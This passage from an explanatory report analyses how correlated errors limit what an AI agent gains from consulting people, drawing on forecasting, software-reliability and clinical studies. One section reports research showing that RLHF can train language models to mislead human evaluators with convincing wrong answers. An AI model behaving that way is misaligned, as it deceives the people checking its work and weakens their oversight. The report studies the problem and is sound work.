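Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that estimates of how forecasters' errors vary together can be quite unstable without large data sets, especially when the correlations are high. According to *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, weighted averages meant to account for accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice, and an important reason is that the weights are unstable. The usual remedy, setting negative weights to zero, may be too cautious when there is plenty of data. Radchenko and colleagues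 let weights go below zero, down to a limit chosen from past results, and applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. In the best cases, it beat a plain average by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

An agent rarely has a comparable record of one developer's estimates. If it suspects that rho is near or above the zero point, it will usually do better to ask somebody else or not ask at all.

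### Double counting

An agent that ignores the correlation will always give the developer's estimate a weight of 0.39 and believe that its typical error has fallen to $781. If the two share 10 moves, the typical error is actually about $952. That is better than $1,000 and close to the $945 that the correct weight would achieve, but the agent is much too confident. If they share all 16, the typical error rises to about $1,042, which is worse than not asking. With these weights, asking makes the estimate worse once rho exceeds about 0.66.

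When the estimates are probabilities, overconfidence can change what the agent does. In the storage folder example, the agent should delete the folder only if it is more than about 95% sure that nothing uses it. Suppose that used and unused folders are equally common, and that the agent and the developer each look at evidence and independently conclude that the folder is 90% likely to be unused. Each has odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying them gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%, so the agent should delete the folder.

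Now suppose the noise in their evidence has a correlation (rho) of 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large for both, the agent should add the logarithms of the two odds and divide the sum by 1 + rho. This gives odds of about 19 to 1, or 94.9%, so the agent should leave the folder alone. If the evidence is identical, the probability stays at 90%. The developer gives the same answer in all three cases, so whether deletion is a good idea depends only on the correlation.

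### Asking more people

An agent might try to make up for overlap by asking several people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how little this may achieve. A set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, they are worth

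n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

independent sources. When rho is 0.25, two people are worth 1.6, five are worth 2.5, ten are worth about 3.1 and a hundred are worth about 3.9. However many people the agent asks, they will never be worth more than four, because the formula approaches 1/rho as n grows. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

The budget example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose every developer remembers 16 moves, and four of them are the same for everyone. Those four get a quarter of the weight in each estimate. As the agent asks more developers, the errors from their other 12 moves average out, but the common four keep their quarter of the weight. The remaining error is as large as if the agent had averaged 64 moves, the number that four developers with no moves in common would remember.

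Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, write that an additional correlated expert contributes "usually very little". They also show that Clemen and Winkler's approach gives bizarre results as errors approach perfect correlation. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same 1/rho limit for experts who give probabilities.

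*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) sets out the strong assumptions behind the simple formula: errors are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and every pair has the same correlation. Real colleagues differ in what they know. The cap of four holds only if each new person overlaps with the others as much as the earlier people did, so a fifth opinion from another department may be worth more than the second, third and fourth from the developer's own team.

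Correlation also weakens the evidence from a unanimous answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2, this rises to about one in 2,000, and with 0.5, to about one in 66. (These correlations are between the normally distributed variables that generate the simulated answers, so they are not values of phi.) Someone who saw only the answers could not tell such a mistake from a case where all the advisers were right.

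### When the agent does not know how good the person is

The calculations so far have treated sA, sH and rho as known. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a human decision maker who already has an estimate and then receives one from an AI, without knowing how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. The human does know how reliable their own estimates are, how much the AI's estimates vary and how closely the two sets move together.

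Byun and Wilder look for a way to use the AI's estimate that never does worse than ignoring it, at any level of quality the human thinks possible, and does better at one or more of those levels. They prove that such a rule exists if the AI's estimates meet some known minimum level of informativeness and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with the human's.

Under the rule, the human subtracts the part of the AI's estimate that they could have predicted from their own, leaving only what is new. Under the two conditions, this remainder is always positively related to the truth. The human can therefore adjust their own estimate by a small multiple of the remainder, chosen to be safe even if the AI is only as informative as the assumed minimum.

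If the errors may be positively correlated, a positive weight on the AI is guaranteed to help exactly when:

largest possible error covariance < lowest possible covariance of the AI's estimate with the truth × share of the human's variance that is noise

Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The more positively correlated the errors might be, the more informative the AI or the noisier the human must be for the condition to hold. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the square of the difference between the two sides of the condition, so it is very small when the condition only just holds.

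Because the human knows how closely the two estimates move together, the condition for a guaranteed gain simplifies to the AI's estimate having a higher covariance with the truth than with the human's own best estimate. For any given level of agreement, the less informative the AI is, the more of that agreement comes from shared errors.

If both sources are unbiased and their quality is known, the condition becomes rho < (first party's standard deviation ÷ second party's standard deviation), which is the zero point derived above. Byun and Wilder also prove that someone who knows the full relationship can benefit from any information that isn't redundant, though it may need a negative weight. Someone uncertain about the relationship has reason to ignore the second source when the correlation is above the zero point. In their simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat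 the human alone only when the human was noisier than the AI.

They extend the guarantee to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund a project. For these choices, the rule overrides the human only when the combined evidence would justify it under pessimistic assumptions about the AI. They also extend the guarantee to numerical predictions whose errors don't follow a normal distribution.

The mathematics doesn't depend on which party is human, so the results also apply when an agent asks a person. The agent's noise then replaces the human's, and the person's informativeness replaces the AI's. A noisy agent has more to gain from asking, and a person whose errors may resemble the agent's must be better informed to compensate.

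Byun and Wilder treat the relationship between the two sets of estimates as known, partly because AI estimates are easy to get, so a scientist can ask a model about hundreds of possible experiments and compare its forecasts with their own. This assumption is much harder to defend when an agent asks a developer, because the agent can't ask for hundreds of estimates just to learn how similar they are to its own. Byun and Wilder expect many of their conclusions to become stronger if other parts of the relationship are uncertain too. The agent also needs to know how noisy its own estimates are, and the robot models whose stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy would not meet that requirement.

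The guarantee for errors that aren't positively correlated may also have limited practical use, since Byun and Wilder found mostly positive correlations in the forecasts they examined.

### A proposed critical correlation

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a single cut-off for error correlation on right-or-wrong questions, above which asking would be pointless. They consider rules that combine a human's and an AI's answers using the confidence each reports. They state that such a rule can beat the better party only if the error correlation, defined in the same way as phi, is below a critical value.

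For two parties with the same accuracy a, the approximation of the critical value is a² ÷ (1 − a). At 50% accuracy it gives 0.5. At 80% it gives 0.64 ÷ 0.2, or 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation. Above about 62% accuracy the formula gives a value greater than 1, so it rules nothing out.

Guo and colleagues write that two parties who are each 80% accurate can gain only if their correlation is below 0.8. They get this figure from a simplified version of their formula, in which the critical correlation roughly equals accuracy. But they derive that version for accuracies near 50%, and they say in a footnote that even the longer formula is exact only near chance and that the threshold for highly accurate parties depends on other quantities, so the 0.8 figure does not follow. They also say that more accurate parties need a lower correlation, and almost perfect ones a correlation near zero,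 but in both versions of their formula the critical correlation rises with accuracy.

A more basic reason to doubt the cut-off comes from their model, in which each party's confidence reveals the strength of its evidence and the noise in that evidence is normally distributed. If the noise is jointly normal and equally large for both parties, averaging their evidence reduces the noise at any correlation below 1. Two parties who are each 80% accurate would reach 88.3% together if the noise were independent, 83.4% if it had a correlation of 0.5 and 80.6% at 0.9. At 0.99, phi is about 0.9, well above the supposed limit, and accuracy still rises to 80.06%. A gain that small would seldom justify an interruption, but the gain shrinks gradually as the correlation rises and reaches zero only when the two parties' evidence is identical.

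One study analysed 4,000 pairs of humans and AI models that had labelled the same images. The 2,153 pairs below the study's threshold gained 4.2% on average from combining answers, while the 1,847 at or above it gained 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect a difference like this whether the gain declines gradually or has a sharp limit, so an agent would do better to estimate the gain than to apply a cut-off.

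### Why accuracy and confidence are not enough

On yes-or-no questions, an agent can't guarantee a gain by relying on how accurate and how confident each party is instead of estimating correlations. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves this even for parties that are perfectly calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the things each party calls 70% likely turn out to be true. Any fixed rule for turning the parties' probabilities into a decision will, on some sets of cases, do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whoever is more confident.

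Averaging can fail even when both estimates are calibrated, as a small example shows. Of 32 folders, 29 are unused and three are in use. The agent gives 30 of them, including the three in use, a 90% chance of being unused, and is certain that the other two are unused. The developer is certain that 27 folders are unused, and gives the remaining five, including the three in use, a 40% chance of being unused.

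Acting alone, the agent would call all 32 folders unused and make three mistakes. The developer would call five of them in use and make two mistakes. Averaging their probabilities gives the three folders in use a 65% chance of being unused, so it also produces three mistakes. With 32 more similar folders on which the agent and developer swap roles, each would make five mistakes alone across all 64, and averaging would produce six.

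In this example, whenever the agent or the developer says a folder is 90% likely to be unused and the other says 40%, the folder is in use. Neither can discover this from their own record, because an agent's calibration shows how often it is right when it says 90%, but not how often it is right when it says 90% and the developer says 40%. Always using the 40% estimate would work perfectly here but fail on other sets of folders.

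Peng and colleagues note that a plain average of the agent's and the human's numerical estimates is never worse, in squared error, than the less accurate of the two. But it can easily be worse than the agent's estimate alone. In the budget example, the average beats the agent's estimate only if rho is below about 0.58.

Peng and colleagues find that combination methods can succeed either when the parties' errors are independent or when somebody has learned from past cases how the parties behave together. They add that we can't generally ensure independence between a human and an algorithm, which leaves learning from past cases.

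*Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) finds that the number of past cases needed to learn a nearly optimal rule for combining experts' forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts if their information can be correlated in any way. If their information is independent once the truth is fixed, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of experts. This favours asking the same few people repeatedly and recording how their answers compare with the agent's and with what turned out to be true.

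Under the theorem, there is one safe way to combine answers without such a record. The agent can follow its own judgement unless the person is certain that judgement is wrong, because a calibrated party who is completely certain is always right. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because that figure may no longer be accurate once you account for the other party's answer. A developer who has just opened the billing program and seen it read the folder is close to completely certain.

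## Why humans and AI systems fail on the same cases without consulting each other

Software engineers ran into correlated errors decades before AI agents began asking people questions. Some proposed N-version programming to make critical software more reliable. Separate programmers write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. The expected gain in reliability depends on that independence, which engineers mostly assumed for years.

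### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

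The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its results. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. But many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. An agent and a developer may likewise fail on the same case for different reasons.

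Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment as a casual class project with too little testing. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own experiments had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that those experiments had never tested whether failures were statistically independent. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had since rejected independence too, and that one of their critics had taken part in that study.

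Using extra versions improved reliability on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004 for groups of three that voted. However, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Many of the faulty programs shared a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle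 that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

The students' shared mistakes also included geometry errors, which suggests that people and AI systems find some of the same parts of the task hard. This is only weak evidence, because Ron and colleagues compared the agents' programs with each other and not with the students'.

### Shared difficulty

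Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They gave each input its own difficulty, which is the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Suppose we pick two programs at random. On any single input, their failures are independent, so if the difficulty is 30%, both fail with a probability of 9%. Averaging over all inputs gives:

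chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Unless all inputs are equally difficult, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If one program has failed, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

This effect can be very large when failures are rare. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and a program has a 10% to 70% chance of failing on each of the rest. On average, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. The actual rate is 0.37%, more than 100 times as high.

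Eckhardt and Lee's formula treats the two programs as random picks from the same population. A person and an AI system may find different things hard, so each needs its own measure of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, made this extension for programs that teams develop by different methods. Applied to an agent and a human, it gives:

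share both wrong = eA × eH + covariance of the two difficulties across cases

Here eA and eH are again the average error rates. The covariance is positive if cases that are harder than average for the agent also tend to be harder than average for the human. Dividing the covariance by √(eA × (1 − eA) × eH × (1 − eH)) gives phi.

Suppose an agent and a developer each judge whether 100 folders are safe to delete. Ninety are easy to judge and ten are hard, perhaps because those ten have misleading names. Within each group, the agent and the developer make errors independently.

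| | 90 easy folders | 10 hard folders | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Developer wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong, on average | 0.06 | 2 | 2.06 |

If we knew only the totals and assumed independence, we would expect the agent and the developer to share 0.5 errors. They actually share about four times as many, because most of the agent's errors are on the folders where the developer is right only half the time. The correlation between their errors (phi) is 0.24 overall, although it is zero within each group. The developer catches 59% of the agent's errors, while an equally accurate developer whose errors were independent of the agent's would catch 90%.

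If the agent flags the ten hard folders and adopts the developer's answers, it will get five right instead of six. But at least one of them is right on eight of the ten folders, so a system that could settle every disagreement by checking the code would get eight right.

### How the covariance can be negative

The covariance is negative if the agent and the developer find different cases hard. Suppose the team agreed in conversation what ten of the folders were for and never wrote it down. The agent gets four of these wrong, but the developer heard the conversation and gets all ten right. Of the other 90, the agent gets one wrong and the developer gets ten wrong, perhaps because checking them means reading long logs.

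The agent still makes five errors in total and the developer ten. But they now share only 0.11 errors on average, so the catch rate is 98%. Two developers with the same overall accuracy can therefore have catch rates of 59% and 98%, depending only on which folders they find hard.

Real examples of negative covariance are scarce. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

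They also warn against choosing a partner only for being different. A second method may fail on different inputs from the first but be so unreliable that it also fails on many of the first method's hard inputs. Conversely, the two best methods may make a worse pair than two weaker ones that differ more. Likewise, an agent choosing whom to ask needs to know how reliable a person is on the cases the agent finds hard. Neither the person's overall accuracy nor how different they are from the agent is enough to determine this.

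### A human reader and a computer aid

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to breast cancer screening. A computer aid marks suspicious features on a mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The paper considers only patients who have cancer, so the only possible error is to miss it.

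In the simpler model, the reader examines the images alone and then looks at the aid's marks. A cancer goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the aid miss it. The probability that both miss it is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates. The reader may also notice the cancer but judge it harmless, and the aid does not protect against that mistake.

Strigini and colleagues considered this model unsuitable. Noticing a feature and judging it may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, so they did not know how to measure how often readers overlook a cancer. It was also unclear whether anyone could estimate the covariance. And the model assumes that the marks don't change how the reader examines the images, which could only be tested by comparing readers with and without marks.

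They therefore proposed another model that needs only quantities a trial can estimate. For each type of case, these are the aid's failure rate and the reader's failure rates when the aid succeeds and when the aid fails. They illustrated the model with made-up figures they considered realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Aid misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the aid succeeds | 14% | 40% |
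| Reader misses it when the aid fails | 18% | 90% |

If 90% of cancers are easy, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. Making the aid fail one tenth as often on easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, because the reader does almost as well on those without the aid. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are much rarer, lowers it to 17.1%.

The figures for difficult cancers could have two explanations. Readers may depend on the aid's marks and so miss more cancers when it fails. Or the "difficult" group may mix moderately hard cancers with nearly invisible ones that both readers and the aid tend to miss. Strigini and colleagues note that only a more detailed analysis could distinguish between these explanations, and that it might require a larger trial than anyone could run.

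### Training on human approval

Training changes which cases an AI system gets wrong, and some training may leave mainly the errors that people fail to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would approve of.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the people judging it would notice 80 of them. Training removes nine tenths of the errors they notice and none of the others, leaving 8 that they notice and 20 that they miss. The model is now much more accurate, but someone who notices the same things as those judges will catch only 8 of the remaining 28 errors, or 29%, down from 80% before training. A catch rate measured on the earlier model would therefore greatly overstate how useful that person is for checking the new one, even though their ability hasn't changed.

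Humans and AI systems can fail on the same cases even if training creates no new errors. Training could make the problem worse by rewarding answers that are wrong but convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, investigated this by comparing an imperfect training reward with one based only on correctness. The second reward went only to right answers in question answering and only to programs that passed every test in programming.

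The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness than when they used the other reward. On the programming task, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. On the question-answering task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing and people often said they were unsure, so some of the difference there may have come from people trusting the answers less rather than getting better at finding mistakes.

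The experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward affects how many errors get past people. It is weaker evidence of how often people would make the same errors without seeing the model's answer. The evaluators read answers and explanations, so some may have accepted mistakes they would not have made themselves. If so, an agent could avoid part of the problem by asking an open question instead of seeking approval for a proposal.

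We also expect the effect to be weaker in agents trained mainly against software tests or other objective checks, but to remain a concern for work that is hard to check automatically, such as deciding whether a report is fair or a plan is sensible.

### Relying on the same records

A few mistakes in a shared source can make the agent's and the human's errors highly correlated. Suppose the inventory has wrong entries for three of 100 folders, and both the agent and the developer trust it. The agent also gets two other folders wrong, and the developer independently gets seven others wrong. On average, they share about 3.1 errors, so the developer catches only 37% of the agent's errors despite being right about 90% of the folders.

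The record looks clear, so the agent is unlikely to flag these three folders, and a developer who reads the record more carefully will do no better.

In the programming experiments, all the programmers worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson had revised theirs carefully after an earlier trial, and they did not think it had caused the shared faults. But Ron and colleagues traced some failures to the specification's ambiguous instructions for comparing angles. Some programs used a method that is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gives different results when the comparison allows for rounding.

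AI models also learn from much of the same news and commentary that people read. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this in forecasts, using 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known between 2019 and 2025. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probability of a "yes" for each question.

Spiro sorted 259 of the questions into five subjects and calculated how much the models and the site's human forecasters overestimated the chance of a "yes" in each. For questions settled before the release of ChatGPT, the models' and humans' overestimates were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across the subjects. On technology questions, both groups overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Spiro interprets this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

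The evidence for that interpretation is weak. With only five subject areas, even a correlation of 0.87 could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.053). The people and the models were also forecasting many of the same events. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions, so if a few likely events did not occur by chance, both would appear too optimistic about technology, whatever they had read. For questions settled after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but Spiro had only 60 of these and could not rule out that the change was due to chance.

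### Consulting the same or a similar model

A person may also get an answer from an AI model before replying to the agent. Suppose a developer would catch 90% of an agent's errors alone, but relays a chatbot's answer in half of all cases. If the chatbot uses the same model as the agent and makes all the same errors, the catch rate falls to 45%. It falls further if the developer uses the chatbot mainly for hard questions, where the agent is also most likely to be wrong. The agent may mistake a repeat of its own answer for a second opinion.

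Using a different model helps only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the group achieved less than 30%.

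Ron and colleagues found that changing the coding agent did not reliably change the errors. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems.

Spiro calculated each model's forecasting error as the probability it gave minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average was 0.77 and barely changed when Spiro excluded 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Under the formula for equally correlated sources, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3.

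Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single source with some noise. But these correlations exaggerate how similarly the models reason, because every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who give every event a probability of about 50%, with small, independent random variations. Both will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't. If those variations have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96. To learn how much the models have in common beyond the unpredictability of events, we would need to compare them with other forecasters on the same questions, using the same measure.

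Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had affected human forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after February 1, 2023, to see whether the community had moved towards the models' forecasts.

On average, the community had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both move towards the truth as news comes in, so Spiro used a regression to separate movement towards the eventual outcome from movement towards the models. After this adjustment, the community had moved an estimated 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7% away from the models to 7.3% towards them. If the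 true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

We can learn little from this result about people who use AI models today. The later human forecasts were made as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the AI forecasts came from models that did not exist then. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, because their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models. A developer asked about an unfamiliar folder has a much stronger reason to ask a chatbot and pass on its answer.

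## How often human and AI errors coincide in recorded data

Researchers have compared answers given separately by people and AI systems on distorted photographs, medical cases, test questions and forecasts. Where answers are either right or wrong, the correlation between human and AI errors (phi) ranges from about 0 to 0.4. Near the top of that range, a person catches far fewer of the AI's errors than the person's accuracy would suggest.

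### Distorted photographs

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and neural networks classify the same images. They distorted 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and ovens, at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Their 145 participants made nearly 29,000 classifications, at least six per image, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks of a kind then standard for image recognition gave a probability for each of the 16 categories.

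People and networks often failed on different images. On some images, at most one of the six people was right but at least four of the five networks were. On others, all six people were right but at most one network was.

Steyvers and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each party has a hidden score for every category, and estimated the correlation between two parties' scores given the true category. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations are between hidden scores, and the corresponding phi values would generally be lower.

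A person and a network had less in common than two people or two networks did, so a weaker partner of the other kind could be more useful than a stronger one of the same kind. In 320 comparisons by Steyvers and colleagues, a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy.

We can use their formula to calculate how close in accuracy a person and a network must be for pairing them to beat pairing two people or two networks. They drew their predicted range using correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With those values, a person who is right 80% of the time gains more from a network than from a second, equally accurate person if the network is right at least 64% of the time. A network that is right 80% of the time gains more from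 a person than from a second, equally accurate network if the person is right at least 57% of the time. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, the network in the first case would need to be right only about 36% of the time.

Gaps this wide are possible only if whoever combines the answers sees detailed scores from both parties and knows how reliable each is. In the experiment, combined accuracy on the noisiest images averaged 75% when the system used both parties' confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse, and 64% when it used none of these. The network's confidence made more difference than the person's, probably because each person gave only one rating while each network gave 16 probabilities.

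In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues asked 171 neuroscientists and three versions of the Llama 2 model to distinguish real summaries of neuroscience studies from versions with altered results. The models agreed more with each other than with the neuroscientists about which of the 100 summaries were hard. Adding a person's answer, weighted by confidence, improved every combination of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the people.

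### Physicians and language models

Medical diagnosis is closer to the questions an agent might ask, since the person is a trained professional and there are thousands of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on descriptions of patients. Physicians had supplied 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

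The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed. If a list counts as right when it contains the correct diagnosis, 30% and 38% are catch rates. They imply a phi of about 0.3 for both the best and the worst model, assuming the catch rate was lowest for the model that missed the fewest diagnoses. The other ranges that Zöller and colleagues report fit that assumption.

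The best model had a lower catch rate even though phi was about the same, because a given phi lowers the catch rate more when the AI makes fewer errors.

Asking more physicians helped considerably. Groups of five missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of all cases, and they listed it in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would have listed it in about 78% of those cases.

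When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they usually chose different ones. They gave the same first answer less often in those cases than overall. This is an advantage of open questions over yes-or-no questions, on which two parties who are both wrong must agree, leaving the agent no sign of the error. If the agent and a physician name different diseases, at least one of them is wrong, so the agent has a reason to order another test even when neither answer is correct.

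Zöller and colleagues also combined the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top and to more accurate sources. Adding one physician improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The researchers regard these improvements as an upper bound on what clinics could expect, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out very common and very difficult ones. All five models are several generations old.

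### Catch rates before and after doctors saw the AI's answer

Campagner and colleagues published counts of how often the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final decision were right in their seven clinical studies. We can use these counts to calculate phi and the catch rate for the first answers, and to see how the catch rate changed once doctors knew the AI's answer.

Of the rates in the table below, only the doctors' accuracy appears in the paper in this form. "Before" means the doctor's first answer, and "after" means the final decision.

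| Study | AI | Doctors' accuracy before | Phi | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | False override rate before | False override rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 0.36 | 52% | 42% | 14% | 5% |
| Spinal X-ray | Real | 79% | 0.01 | 78% | 86% | 21% | 11% |
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 0.04 | 73% | 66% | 23% | 20% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 0.35 | 33% | 29% | 29% | 17% |
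| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 0.16 | 57% | 49% | 24% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | Simulated | 78% | 0.37 | 46% | 39% | 15% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 0.13 | 73% | 63% | 15% | 10% |

The doctors' accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they would catch. In five of the studies, their accuracy was between 73% and 79%, but their catch rate before they saw the AI's answer ranged from 46% to 78%. The small-bowel and spinal X-ray studies differ by only one percentage point in accuracy but 32 points in catch rate.

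The catch rate fell in six of the seven studies once doctors had seen the AI's answer. The false override rate fell in all seven, because the AI also corrected many of the doctors' mistakes. The final decisions were more accurate than the first answers in every study.

The colorectal study has the most data, with 10,580 answers from endoscopists who judged video clips of lesions and used a real AI system. The AI was wrong in 2,865 of those cases. If the endoscopists' errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have answered about 2,200 of these cases correctly. They answered 1,494 correctly before seeing the AI's answer and 1,199 after. So they lost about 700 correct answers because their errors already overlapped with the AI's, and another 295 because they saw its answer.

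That 295 is a net figure. The endoscopists abandoned 540 correct answers after seeing a wrong one from the AI, but in 245 other cases they and the AI were both wrong at first and the final decision was right.

In the ECG, bleeding and small-bowel studies, people also missed more of the AI's errors because they made the same errors themselves than because they had seen the AI's answer. Seeing the answer caused more of the misses in the knee study and slightly more in the ulcerative colitis study. Having people answer before they see the AI's proposal prevents only the misses caused by seeing it.

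A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily make the person less useful to an agent. If the colorectal AI were an agent that always adopted the endoscopist's first answer, it would gain 1,494 correct answers and lose 1,078, a net gain of 416. If it always adopted the final decision, made after the endoscopist saw the AI's answer, it would gain 1,199 and lose 424, a net gain of 775, which is nearly twice as large.

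That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. When people saw the AI's answer, they caught 295 fewer of its errors and wrongly overruled it 654 fewer times, so showing the answer does more harm than good if missing an AI error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as wrongly overruling the AI. Missing an error would easily be that much worse when the result is an irreversible deletion. For such a decision, an agent would do better to get the person's own answer first and act on that.

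In five of the studies, the AI was simulated and researchers chose which answers it got wrong, so phi partly reflects their choices and doesn't show which cases real systems find hard. The X-ray study used a real AI but only 12 images, so the AI's errors must come from just a few of them, and a phi close to zero could easily be due to chance.

The X-ray, knee and ECG rows also have more answers than the number of doctors multiplied by the number of cases. For example, there are 840 ECG answers, but the study is described as having 21 participants and 20 ECGs, which would give 420. Campagner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

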